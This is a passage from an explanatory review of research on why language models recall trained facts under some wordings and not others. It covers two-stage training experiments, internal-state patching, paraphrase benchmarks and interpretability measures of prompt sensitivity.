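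Accuracy fell on one form of request, "The city that is the capital of X is", from 89.5% to 80.1%, although this request ends in the same words as the trained statement. The reason is unclear.

The main contrast also appeared when the team trained models on capitals, currencies, populations, founders of organisations and birth years together. On list entries, the five-form model scored between 97% and 99% for every relation. The statement-only model scored below 4% for every relation except birth years, where it scored 34%, apparently because a year more naturally follows a colon.

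### Wrong answers, other relations and longer training

If the first stage teaches the model how to answer a form of request, its facts shouldn't need to be true, or even to be about capitals. In one control, Jang and colleagues used labelled entries that paired every country with another country's capital. After the usual second stage, the model answered 63.9% of list entries correctly. In another control, the first stage covered only currencies, and the model later answered 90.0% of list entries about capitals correctly. Both results are far above zero, but the exact differences mean little because neither control's first stage matched the original in length or mix of forms.

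More training on the facts barely helped. When the researchers made the second stage four times as long for the statement-only model, its accuracy on list entries was still 0.0% in every run, and its accuracy on "The capital of X:" rose only from 2.4% to 4.5%. This is evidence against the idea that the model only needed to learn the facts more thoroughly.

A few examples of the other forms did help. In another test, the first stage contained only statements, and the researchers wrote a small share of the second-stage facts in the five forms. They then tested facts that the model had seen only as statements. Accuracy on list entries was 12.2% with 1% of the facts in the five forms, 38.1% with 5%, and 74.4% with 20%. When the 5% consisted of ordinary rewordings of the statement instead, accuracy was only 0.3%, so the variety had to include something close to the form of the test.

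A model can also learn the facts first and the form of request afterwards. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, had Qwen2.5-1.5B memorise 100 invented facts about authors, with a meaningless symbol between subject and object. They then trained it on 50 of these facts in one ordinary wording. The model gave the right object for 98% of the 100 facts when tested in ten wordings it had not seen. With only one fact in the second step, the figure was 76%. The scoring was lenient, since the right name could appear anywhere in the next 50 tokens.

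This worked much better than fine-tuning on questions after training on a single fixed biography per person, probably because the memorised pairs contained no other details that the model could use as clues. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) proves a compatible result for very simple models. Later training does not need to revisit every fact, but it must cover enough of the combinations of relation and wording in which the model first learned the facts. Otherwise the model may be unable to retrieve stored facts in the new format.

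### The last words before the answer

Whether the statement-only model answers correctly depends largely on how the request ends. Changing "- Capital of X:" to "- Capital of X is" raised its accuracy from 0.0% to 94.8%. Adding an unrelated 30-token passage to the start of a request made almost no difference.

Jang and colleagues chose 16 request forms in advance. For each form, they counted how many of the final tokens in "The capital of X is" also came immediately before the answer, treating the country's name as one token.

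| Matching final tokens | Number of forms | Average accuracy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | "- Capital of X:" |
| 1 | 3 | 2% | "For X, the capital is" |
| 2 | 4 | 42% | "The capital in X is" |
| 3 | 4 | 59% | "The main city of X is" |
| 4 | 4 | 97% | "So the capital of X is" |

The number of matching tokens is only a rough guide to the score. "The capital in X is" matches two tokens and scored 89%, while "The main city of X is" matches three and scored 19%. Replacing the word "capital" evidently lowered the score more than changing a preposition did. Among the forms that keep "capital", the average scores for one to four matching tokens were 2%, 72%, 92% and 97%.

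Word order may also explain part of the pattern. In all three forms with a single matching token, the country comes before the capital, while in every form with two or more, the country comes directly before "is". The large jump between one token and two could therefore come from word order, match length, or both.

Li (2026), in *User as Engram*, found a similar pattern in models with a very different design. These models have a memory table and use the last few tokens of the text to choose which entries to read. Li added each fact by changing only the entries for one wording, then tested it in that wording and four others. Across four facts, the right answer came first for all 4 of the original wordings and 6 of the 16 new ones.

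A fact written for "My doctor's name is Dr." also worked for "My GP is Dr.", but one written for "My favorite spice is" failed for "I love the spice". The ending did not always predict the result. "My preferred spice is" failed even though it also ends in "spice is", and "Globex's day begins at" succeeded even though it shares only its last word with "Globex office hours start at". When Li wrote each fact for all five wordings, every wording worked.

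The two studies are similar partly because Li's models are designed to look up table entries by the last few tokens. Pythia has no such table, so its dependence on the last words must have come from training. Li's paraphrase test also used only four facts and a model with 178 million parameters.

### The state just before the answer

Each of Pythia-410M's 24 layers produces a vector for every token, and the model predicts the start of its answer from the vector for the prompt's last token. Jang and colleagues call this vector the context state. It is the vector for the colon in "- Capital of X:" and for "is" in "The capital of X is".

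To test whether this state causes the failures, they ran the statement-only model on "The capital of X is" and saved the context state from an early layer. They then ran the model on "- Capital of X:" and replaced the vector at the colon with the saved one, leaving the prompt unchanged. Accuracy rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. It did not recover when they used a random vector of the same length or replaced the vector at the country's name instead. The reverse swap, from the list entry into the statement, cut accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%.

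To test whether the saved vector already contained the answer, the researchers took it from a statement about a different country. The model still gave the right capital for the country in the list entry 95.1% of the time. Vectors from "The currency of X is" and "The population of X is" worked nearly as well, at 94.6% and 92.8%. Since the replacement didn't supply the capital, it seems to have let the model's later layers find the capital using the country's name, which was still in the prompt.

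These figures are for layer 4, where much of the effect comes from the last word. A vector from "The weather today is", which names no country, gave 73.4% at that layer. At layer 6 it gave 1.8%, while vectors from statements about countries still gave 70% to 78%, so by then the useful state depends on more than the word "is".

Much of the effect comes from a single direction, a fixed vector that can be added to any context state. The researchers computed it as the average difference between the states for "The value of X is" and "The value of X:", so it contains nothing about capitals. Adding it raised accuracy on list entries from 0.0% to 92.1%, and on "The capital of X:" from 2.4% to 98.3%. When they removed this direction from the vector that restores list entries, accuracy fell to 1.0%.

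The direction also carried over to other relations. A direction derived from the birth-year facts gave 91.0% on capitals, compared with 92.1% for the one derived from capitals. The capitals direction gave 96.9% on birth years, compared with 97.1% for the birth-year direction. This transfer is less surprising given that the direction mostly records whether a prompt ends in "is" or in a colon. It is best read as the internal counterpart of the dependence on last words, not as separate evidence for it.

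Replacing a model's internal states can also recover facts that it fails to use in reasoning. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) copied Qwen2.5-7B's vector for the subject from one layer to another. This raised the model's accuracy on two-step questions about newly learned biomedical facts from 12% to 50%.

### Shifting the state while the model learns

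Swapping states in a finished model shows what blocks an answer but not how the block arose, so Jang and colleagues changed the context state during the second stage only. They started from the statement-only model and used the same sentences about the new facts. Just before each capital, they added a vector that moved the state toward the average state for another form of request. For each sentence, they randomly picked a shift toward the list entry, the labelled entry or the question, or no shift. They then tested the model without any shift on "The capital of X:", a form they had not used to compute the shifts.

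| Model and facts | No shift | Random shift | Shift toward other forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, capitals | 2.4% | 10.0% | 94.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B, capitals | 26.6% | 33.2% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, capitals | 48.2% | 72.2% | 99.3% |
| Pythia-410M, birth years | 24.6% | 44.5% | 98.3% |

Accuracy on the trained statement stayed above 99% throughout. A plausible explanation is that a model learns to produce an answer from whatever state it is in when trained on the fact. If that state resembles the one for a request that ends in a colon, the model can later answer such requests. Training on five forms may have a similar effect without intervention, since it made the states for list entries and statements more alike in the later layers.

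On this account, the first stage changes how the model stores each new fact as well as how it reads a request, so the fact and the ability to retrieve it are less separate than the study's title implies.

The test form was only partly new, because all three forms used for the shifts also end in a colon. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a random shift produced nearly half of the gain, so some of the benefit there may come from preventing the model from tying a fact to one exact state, whatever the direction of the shift.

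### What may differ in larger models

These models had 410 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and most of the facts were invented. Jang and colleagues point out that learning from natural text may involve other mechanisms, and that the context state doesn't explain every failure of recall. The results also depend on what a model has already learned about a form of request. When the first stage contained only statements, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60.3% of list entries, against 4.0% for Pythia-1.4B and 4.8% for Llama-3.2-1B. All three reached 99.7% after training on five forms. Adding the single direction raised Qwen's score from 60.3% to 99.3%, but the score was still 94.4% when that direction was removed from the full replacement vector, so this model must have other ways to reach the answer.

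When a model is trained on far more varied text and then trained to answer people, its training data includes many kinds of lists, questions and instructions, so it is unlikely to fail completely on a form as common as a list entry. O'Neill and colleagues found that even training on repetitions of one statement was enough for Qwen3 models to answer paraphrased questions.

Models with experience of many forms of request still have this problem. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, taught new facts to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, which were already practised at answering questions. The models generally did best when the test had the same format as the training text, though training on questions and answers helped them fill gaps in encyclopedia-style articles more than training on articles did. Training on articles did not carry over well to questions. Since these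 models already knew how to answer questions, unfamiliarity with the request can't be the whole explanation. An article contains many facts, so the models may have tied each fact to the surrounding text, as in the biographies.

Other models also show signs that a fact can remain after the model stops answering questions about it correctly. O'Neill and colleagues taught Qwen3 a series of facts by repetition and found 54 cases in which it later failed every question about an earlier fact. In the median case, the sentence stating that fact kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned it. About two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later. However, a raised probability for one sentence is indirect evidence, and the researchers did not show that the correct answers could be recovered.

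In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested recoverability more directly by giving 16 open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, the first token of the correct answer and letting them continue. For answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Some of the corrected answers may have been good guesses, because the first token is a clue. But the models continued a correct first token more confidently than a wrong one that fitted the question equally well and had been equally probable. This suggests that the models had stored some information about answers they had failed to produce.

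GPT-5 and Gemini 3 are the strongest models tested for this kind of failure. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it when given the article's text up to that point. By this standard, the models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first, they could not reliably recall 25% to 33% of them. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly.

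The standard for known facts was stricter than the one for stored facts, which widens the gap. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as known only if it succeeded on all four questions. Two of the four were rewordings, and the other two asked for the subject instead of the object. Calderon and colleagues found that models had more trouble with these reversed questions, so rewording alone accounts for only part of the 25% to 33%.

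## Thirteen models on reworded benchmark questions

In the two-stage experiment, the researchers chose which facts the models learned. People usually compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with one wording each. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions in four benchmarks. Overall scores hardly changed, but answers to individual questions often did.

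The SimpleQA and TruthfulQA benchmarks test factual knowledge, while GSM8K and the harder MATH-500 test mathematics. The samples ranged from 152 questions for MATH-500 to 1,129 for SimpleQA. The 13 models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini from OpenAI, two Llama models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5 7B and six sizes of Qwen 3. None of them is among the strongest models of late 2026.

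GPT-4.1-mini wrote each paraphrase following a hint, such as to reorder the clauses or sound more casual. About eight paraphrases per GSM8K problem passed the automatic checks of meaning. The tested models always chose the most probable next word, so random sampling can't explain the differences between wordings.

For mathematics, the team compared final answers and treated equivalent forms such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same. For factual questions, four models labelled each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted (for replies such as "I don't know"), and at least three had to agree.

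### Steady averages and unsteady answers

The table gives the results for three of the models. A mismatch means the outcome for the original wording differs from the most common outcome across the paraphrases. A conflict means a question's wordings produce at least two different outcomes.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Mismatches | Conflicts |
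|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | SimpleQA | 0.9% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 30.9% | 28.8% | 19.0% | 29.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | GSM8K | 84.9% | 80.0% | 10.6% | 28.5% |
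| Llama-3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 49.2% | 52.4% | 22.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | SimpleQA | 1.1% | 0.9% | 21.8% | 47.2% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 18.3% | 23.1% | 39.2% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | GSM8K | 83.1% | 77.4% | 11.4% | 31.7% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | MATH-500 | 80.7% | 73.5% | 11.9% | 21.5% |

Across the 13 models, average accuracy usually differed from accuracy on the original wording by less than 5 points and never by more than 7.3. The averages stay steady because gains and losses largely cancel out. GPT-4.1 answered 309 of 405 TruthfulQA questions correctly in their original wording. On 18 of those, most paraphrases did not get a correct answer. On 13 of the other 96, most paraphrases did. The net loss was only five questions, or 1.2 points, although 31 questions changed between correct and not correct. Another six changed between incorrect and not attempted, which brings the total to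 37 questions and the mismatch rate to 9.1%.

The highest mismatch rate was 23.3%, for Qwen-3 0.6B on MATH-500, where every mismatch is a change in correctness. Qwen-3 1.7B had almost the same rate on TruthfulQA, but about half of its mismatches there were between a wrong answer and no attempt.

Qwen-3 0.6B gave conflicting results on 47.6% of GSM8K problems, getting each right under some wordings and wrong under others. Qwen-3 1.7B had nearly as many conflicts on SimpleQA (47.2%), but almost all of them were between a wrong answer and a refusal to answer, since it answered only 2.4% of the questions correctly under any wording. Llama-3.1 8B looks very stable on SimpleQA because it declined to answer about 96% of the questions.

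On GSM8K, average accuracy fell for all 13 models, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. Faulty paraphrases could account for the entire drop. Human annotators disagreed with the automatic checks on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs they examined, and a model that correctly solves an altered problem gets no credit. A few bad paraphrases have much less effect when each question is scored by its most common outcome, and by that measure GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by only 0.4 points.

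### Facts compared with mathematics

The stronger models had far fewer mismatches in mathematics than on factual questions. Much of this difference probably comes from accuracy, which limits how often correctness can change. GPT-3.5 on MATH-500 and Qwen-2.5 7B on TruthfulQA were both right 44.8% of the time with the original wording, and their mismatch rates were 17.2% and 17.5%. GPT-4o on MATH-500 (79% accurate) and GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA (76%) had mismatch rates of 9.7% and 9.1%. These comparisons are rough because they involve different models and the factual tests have a third possible outcome, but they give little reason to think that mathematical answers survive rewording better than factual ones at the same level of accuracy.

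Scoring math answers only as right or wrong also hides some of the variation. When Llama-3 8B answered two randomly chosen wordings of a MATH-500 problem, one answer was right and the other wrong 11% of the time, but the final answers differed 45% of the time, because the model often gave different wrong answers to the same problem. For GPT-4.1, the two figures were 3% and 5%, because it made few errors.

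### Size and written reasoning in Qwen 3

Faghih and colleagues ran each Qwen 3 model twice, once answering directly and once writing out its reasoning first. The table shows the mismatch rate without reasoning, then with it.

| Parameters | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9.1% → 28.4% | 21.9% → 20.0% | 17.7% → 12.5% | 23.3% → 11.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 21.8% → 13.7% | 23.1% → 17.7% | 11.4% → 7.2% | 11.9% → 1.6% |
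| 4 billion | 20.3% → 18.8% | 19.0% → 10.9% | 5.7% → 3.8% | 7.3% → 3.0% |
| 8 billion | 16.3% → 20.2% | 15.7% → 8.0% | 4.8% → 2.8% | 8.4% → 2.2% |
| 14 billion | 16.3% → 19.2% | 11.7% → 9.9% | 3.3% → 3.1% | 5.6% → 2.9% |
| 32 billion | 15.0% → 20.5% | 13.7% → 9.5% | 4.1% → 3.1% | 6.2% → 2.1% |

Larger models were generally more stable, though most of the improvement had come by 8 or 14 billion parameters. Reasoning lowered the mismatch rate at every size on three of the four benchmarks. The largest model still had mismatches on 9.5% of TruthfulQA questions with reasoning, and on 2% to 3% of the mathematics problems.

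On SimpleQA, reasoning raised the mismatch rate at four of the six sizes. None of these models got more than 5% of the original questions right, so there was little knowledge for reasoning to retrieve. Reasoning mainly changed how often the smallest model tried to answer. It declined 90% of the questions without reasoning. With reasoning, it declined 38% and got nearly all the others wrong, so its outcomes could vary more.

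The two runs did not cover the same questions, which weakens the comparison. For the 32-billion-parameter model on TruthfulQA, the results include 388 questions without reasoning and 275 with it. If the missing questions were harder to answer or to mark, their absence would make reasoning look more helpful than it was. The counts are much closer on the mathematics tests, so the improvement there is better supported.

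### Whether one right answer shows hidden knowledge

GPT-4.1 answered 49.2% of SimpleQA questions correctly under at least one wording and 25.0% under all of them. On TruthfulQA, the corresponding figures were 85.7% and 58.5%. Faghih and colleagues interpret such gaps as a sign that a model has knowledge it cannot reliably retrieve.

The exact size of the gaps is uncertain because the study's figures aren't fully consistent. GPT-4.1 answered 27% of TruthfulQA questions correctly under some wordings but not others. All of these should count as conflicts, but the reported conflict rate is 21%. The study also gives two values for GPT-4.1's strict accuracy on GSM8K, 70.0% and 87.2%.

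Guessing can also produce a large gap, as with the program that tossed a coin for yes-or-no questions. Suppose a model guesses independently under each wording, with a 20% chance of being right each time. With six wordings, it will be right at least once with probability 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%, and right every time with probability 0.2⁶, or less than 0.01%. If we used any-wording accuracy to measure knowledge, we would conclude that this model knows nearly three quarters of the answers.

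Faghih and colleagues again reply that lucky guesses are this likely only when there are few options, and their SimpleQA results support this. With reasoning, Qwen-3 1.7B attempted 79% of the original questions, but it was right under at least one wording for only 4.7%. Evidently, a model that knows few of the answers doesn't get many right on this test by trying repeatedly.

The defence is weaker when a model can narrow the options. A model that has learned that a painter was French and worked in the 1800s may have only a few plausible birthplaces to choose from. Partial knowledge also seems to help more on TruthfulQA than on SimpleQA. Qwen-3 0.6B got none of the original SimpleQA questions right, but it got 20% of the TruthfulQA questions right in their original wording and 43% right in at least one wording.

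Chance alone is a poor explanation even for that model's results. Independent guesses with its average accuracy of 21% would be right at least once in three wordings about half the time, and more often with more wordings, but the model managed only 43%. Its correct answers must have clustered on particular questions. Still, a model can learn both a popular misconception and its correction from its training text, so one correct answer shows that it can produce the correction, but not that it normally would.

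Faghih and colleagues also tried to recover the supposed hidden knowledge by having models paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of seven models got more questions right, but most of them also guessed more. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its incorrect answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%. GPT-4.1 is better evidence for the method, since its correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% with almost no increase in incorrect ones.

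### The case for scoring the best wording

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* makes a more careful case for giving credit for the best wording. It compares models trained on English text with models trained on a Spanish translation of the same text, so the training data contained the same facts. On ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, the English model with a billion parameters scored 71.6% and the Spanish one 66.3%. When they had to write their own answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%. The multiple-choice gap therefore seems to come largely from the phrasing of the options, although both scores on the written version were low.

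ParaEval, the researchers' best-wording method, uses up to six versions of each option and gives option i the score

sᵢ = maxⱼ log P(aᵢⱼ | q)

where q is the question and aᵢⱼ is version j of option i. The model's answer is the option with the highest score. The researchers note that an average over the versions would instead measure how robust the model is to phrasing.

One of their experiments also bears on the guessing objection. Replacing only the correct option with its most favourable paraphrase raised the small English model's accuracy on ARC-Easy by about 8 points. Doing this only for the wrong options lowered accuracy by about 12. Trying several wordings of an option and keeping the most favourable makes the model more likely to choose it, whether it is right or wrong, so a rise from rewording the correct option is not in itself evidence of knowledge. ParaEval controls for this by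 giving every option the same number of tries. Any-wording accuracy does not, because it counts a question as correct if the model answers any one wording correctly, however many others it gets wrong.

### Paraphrases written to cause errors

Ordinary paraphrases may miss the wordings that cause the most errors. *Hallucination-R1* describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained to find those wordings. During training, it received a reward for paraphrases that differed from one another and made a second small model, Qwen2.5-3B, give a wrong answer. It received no reward if a judge model, DeepSeek-V3, labeled the meaning as changed.

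The researchers then tested other models on reworded versions of questions those models had answered correctly in the original wording. The table shows failure rates on SimpleQuestions, an older set of factual questions.

| Model answering | Wrong after one paraphrase | Wrong after at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.6% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8% | 51.4% |
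| GPT-5 | 9.9% | 26.0% |

On two other sets of questions, GPT-5 failed on 6% to 8% of questions after one paraphrase and on 15% to 18% after five. It was much more robust than the other models, but paraphrases that made a small model fail sometimes made GPT-5 fail too.

The paraphrases that cause errors tend to depart further from the original. On TruthfulQA, 80% of the trained model's paraphrases scored above 0.9 on a diversity scale from 0 to 1, compared with 55% of those that DeepSeek-V3 wrote without special training. Errors also depend on the question. If each paraphrase had an independent 39.8% chance of misleading DeepSeek-V3, at least one of five would mislead it on 92% of questions. The actual figure was 51%, so the errors were concentrated on certain questions.

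These rates do not estimate how often everyday rewording causes failures. They also depend on which model writes the paraphrases. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-32B failed 25% of the time on paraphrases from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 48% on those from the 3-billion-parameter model. The same judge approved paraphrases in training and in the test, so the paraphrasing model may have learned to make subtle changes of meaning that the judge misses. *Hallucination-R1* reports further analyses suggesting that shifts in meaning are not the main cause of the failures, but a different judge would be a stronger check.

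### Memorised test questions

Public benchmarks often end up in training text. A model might then answer the original question from memory but fail on a paraphrase because it never learned to work the answer out. If so, rewording would mostly turn right answers into wrong ones.

Faghih and colleagues found that rewording turned some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, and they argue that memorisation therefore can't be the whole explanation. On GSM8K, for example, going by the most common outcome, GPT-4.1 lost 17 of the 912 problems it had solved in the original wording and gained 13 of the 58 it had not, a net loss of four problems out of 970.

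Changes in both directions do not rule out a smaller effect of memorisation. Average accuracy fell on GSM8K for every model and on MATH-500 for 11 of the 13. Memorisation would cause such a fall, but so would faulty paraphrases. A memorised answer might also survive rewording if the new wording still elicits it. Memorisation would then make a model look more consistent, and comparing wordings would not detect it.

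### The newest models on easy questions

Models are less likely to have memorised newly written questions. Kelly and colleagues wrote new starting questions for Humanity's First Exam, whose 544 prompts form 136 groups of four. One prompt shows coffee mugs, and the model must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

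The five best models succeeded at least once on every group. They scored 96% to 98% on single tries, but their scores for consistent success ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 8 to 80 points. This gap resembles the one between any-wording and strict accuracy, but the prompts in a group can differ in their objects or layout as well as their wording.

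Repetition alone would also lower the consistent score. A model with an independent 97% chance of answering correctly on each try would get all four tries right only 88.5% of the time, even with identical prompts. *EarthRecord* (2026) gave each of several recent models the same 226 questions about satellite images three times, without rewording them. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on some tries and wrong on others for 13 questions (6%), Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 28 (12%) and the weaker GPT-6 Luna for 100 (44%).

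Many of the remaining errors on Humanity's First Exam have little to do with language. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual tasks than with text and symbols.

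## What changes inside a model when the wording changes

Benchmark results show how often rewording changes an answer, but they do little to explain why. Two studies from 2026 look for a general explanation inside the model. One measures how far rewording moves a model's internal vectors, and the other measures how rewording changes the way a question's words combine to favour an answer.

### A limit on how far an answer can move

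Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the later part of a model as a function that takes the vector h at some layer and outputs the log probability the model gives to the right answer. Two wordings of a prompt produce two vectors, h₀ and h₁, whose difference is Δh.

The gradient g lists how strongly the output responds to a small change in each number in h₀. Multiplying each response by the actual change, then adding the results, gives a first-order estimate of the effect of rewording:

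change in log probability ≈ g · Δh = ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖ × cos θ

Here ‖g‖ and ‖Δh‖ are the lengths of the two vectors, and θ is the angle between them. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the size of the estimated change can't exceed ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖.

Suppose h contains only two numbers and g is (0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5. One rewording shifts h by (3, −4) and another shifts it by (4, 3). Both shifts have length 5, so the bound is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 for each. The first rewording changes the log probability by 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5, enough to raise a probability from 5% to about 61%. The second changes it by 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, which leaves the probability unchanged.

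A high bound therefore means that a large change is possible, but not that it is likely. The bound is also approximate, because a first-order estimate is reliable only for small shifts.

Liu and Chu calculated the bound for 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters. They put multiple-choice questions in 12 templates (the fixed text around a question). In Llama-3.2-3B, the gradient shrank in later layers, but the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 to about 70. The bound rose with depth in all 11 models. In an image classifier they trained for comparison, pictures of the same kind moved closer together through most of the layers. They conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because they push equivalent prompts apart.

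Liu and Chu's comparison is uneven because they scaled every vector to length 1 for the image classifier, which limits distances to 2, but not for the language models. The language models' vectors usually grow longer from layer to layer, so the distance between two prompts could increase even if the angle between them did not.

Within each family of models, a higher average bound went with a higher PromptSensiScore, the share of template pairs on which a model is right under one template and wrong under the other. Each family had only two or three models, so this is weak evidence about models in general.

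An intervention gives better evidence that these internal differences matter. Liu and Chu ran a model on one wording, replaced its vector at a chosen layer with the vector from another wording, and then ran the remaining layers. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap in log probability between wordings was 2.49. Swapping the vectors a quarter of the way through the model reduced the gap to 1.66, compared with 1.06 at the halfway point and 0.73 at three quarters. The effect of wording evidently passes through these vectors. But a later swap replaces more of the finished computation, so the gap should shrink even if distance between the vectors doesn't make an answer unstable.

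### Why templates outweigh questions

Before a model calculates probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score. Liu and Chu measured how much of the variation in these scores came from the template and how much from the question. The template accounted for more in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2.

A template can raise or lower the scores of all the options together, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the models mostly ignored the questions. If one template gives A a score of 5 and B a score of 3, and another gives them 9 and 7, both scores rise by 4 but A still leads by 2. Some of the 12 templates end in "Answer:" and others stop right after the last option, which probably affects how likely the model is to produce a letter next. Jang and colleagues' work on the state just before the answer also showed that a prompt's ending can matter a lot.

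How far the vectors move also depends on the kind of change. In most comparisons, typing errors moved them furthest, followed by errors in spacing, capitals or punctuation, and then by paraphrases. Typing errors break familiar words into unusual tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens intact. The study is inconsistent on whether replacing a word with a synonym moves the vectors more or less than shifting the words' positions.

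### How words combine

Qin and colleagues argue that distance between vectors is too crude a measure. They compared 15 models with versions trained further to follow instructions. By their own measure, the further-trained version was less sensitive in 14 of the 15 pairs, but in six pairs its vectors for different templates were farther apart than the original's. This doesn't refute Liu and Chu's bound, because the bound also depends on the gradient. It fits the ParaRel finding that vectors can cluster by phrasing without making answers inconsistent.

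Their alternative is to measure interactions, the effects that words have in combination. Their example is "He is a green hand", in which "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner. To find the interaction, they hide words and record how the model's score for the right answer changes. The score is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the answer's probability. For two words, the interaction is

I = score with both − score with the first only − score with the second only + score with neither

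Suppose the score is −2 with both words hidden, −1.8 with only "green" visible, −1.5 with only "hand" visible and 1 with both visible. On its own, "green" adds only 0.2 and "hand" only 0.5. The interaction between them is 1 + 1.8 + 1.5 − 2 = 2.3.

The same method works for larger groups of words, with alternating plus and minus signs. Adding up all the interactions always reproduces the model's score exactly, because of a rule of arithmetic that holds for any function. Qin and colleagues nevertheless treat this as support for reading interactions as the model's internal logic. Their finding that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions nearly reproduce the score is more informative, because arithmetic doesn't guarantee it.

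The sensitivity measure, IPS, compares each strong interaction under two templates. It divides the size of the change in the interaction by the average of its two absolute values, then averages the results over interactions, questions and pairs of templates. An interaction that stays the same scores 0, and one that changes sign scores 2, the maximum.

In one example, the model has to say which animal does not lay eggs, and "Answers" in the template is changed to "ANSWERS". The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely moves, from 0.624 to 0.608, and this change scores 0.03. The interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" falls from 0.518 to −0.059, which scores 2. A fall to −0.518 would also have scored 2, so the measure treats an interaction that ends just below zero the same as one that fully reverses.

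The 50 open models had IPS scores between 1.27 and 1.75, although the templates differed only in details such as capitals and colons. Most strong interactions changed sign or at least doubled or halved even when the model's answer stayed the same, so a stable answer does not require stable interactions. Still, models with higher IPS tended to give less consistent answers.

### Four factors linked to lower sensitivity

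Qin and colleagues found that IPS was lower in models further trained on instructions, larger models and dense models, and also when the prompt included solved examples. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. The table gives one comparison for each of the first three factors.

| Factor | Model with higher IPS | Model with lower IPS |
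|---|---|---|
| Further training | Llama 3 8B, base: 1.655 | Llama 3 8B, instruct: 1.473 |
| Size | Llama 2 7B, chat: 1.691 | Llama 2 70B, chat: 1.433 |
| Architecture | Qwen3-30B-A3B, instruct (mixture of experts): 1.580 | Qwen3-4B, instruct (dense): 1.483 |

There are exceptions. OLMoE had a slightly higher score after instruction training, and OLMo 2 hardly improved between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The result for size also depends on the measure. In Llama-2-chat, IPS fell with size, even though the spread of the model's scores across prompts had risen slightly in an earlier test.

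These comparisons use finished models, which makes causes hard to identify. Qin and colleagues name supervised fine-tuning as the factor, but instruct models have often had other kinds of training too. To compare architectures, they matched four pairs of models by the number of parameters used per token, and the mixture-of-experts model was more sensitive in every pair. But one pair compared a Qwen1.5 model with a Qwen2.5 model, so the training data probably differed as well. Qin and colleagues suggest that a new template may send the same words through different subnetworks, but they did not test this.

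Solved examples are easier to study because a researcher can add them to the prompt without changing the model. Adding them reduced sensitivity in every model tested, and the first example usually produced the largest drop. However, the prompts with examples also included an instruction to pick one option and give only its letter, which the basic templates lacked. Some of the benefit may have come from that instruction.

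All four factors reduced sensitivity most for interactions involving up to a third of the words, and least for those involving more than two thirds. These larger interactions were also the least stable to begin with. Qin and colleagues infer that models learn stable simple combinations more easily than stable complex ones.

Arithmetic may account for part of this pattern. An interaction between two words combines four scores, while one among ten words combines 1,024. If each score varied independently by a similar amount, the ten-word interaction would vary 16 times as much as the two-word one. The shared pattern describes where the improvement appears but doesn't establish a common cause.

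### A counting task with a wrong default

A narrower task lets us look at individual steps. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked Llama-3.2-3B to count the word "apple" in a list consisting only of that word repeated ten times.

| Wording of the request | Answer |
|---|---|
| "Count the number of times 'apple' appears in this list" | 14 |
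| "How many times does the word 'apple' appear in the following list" | 10 |
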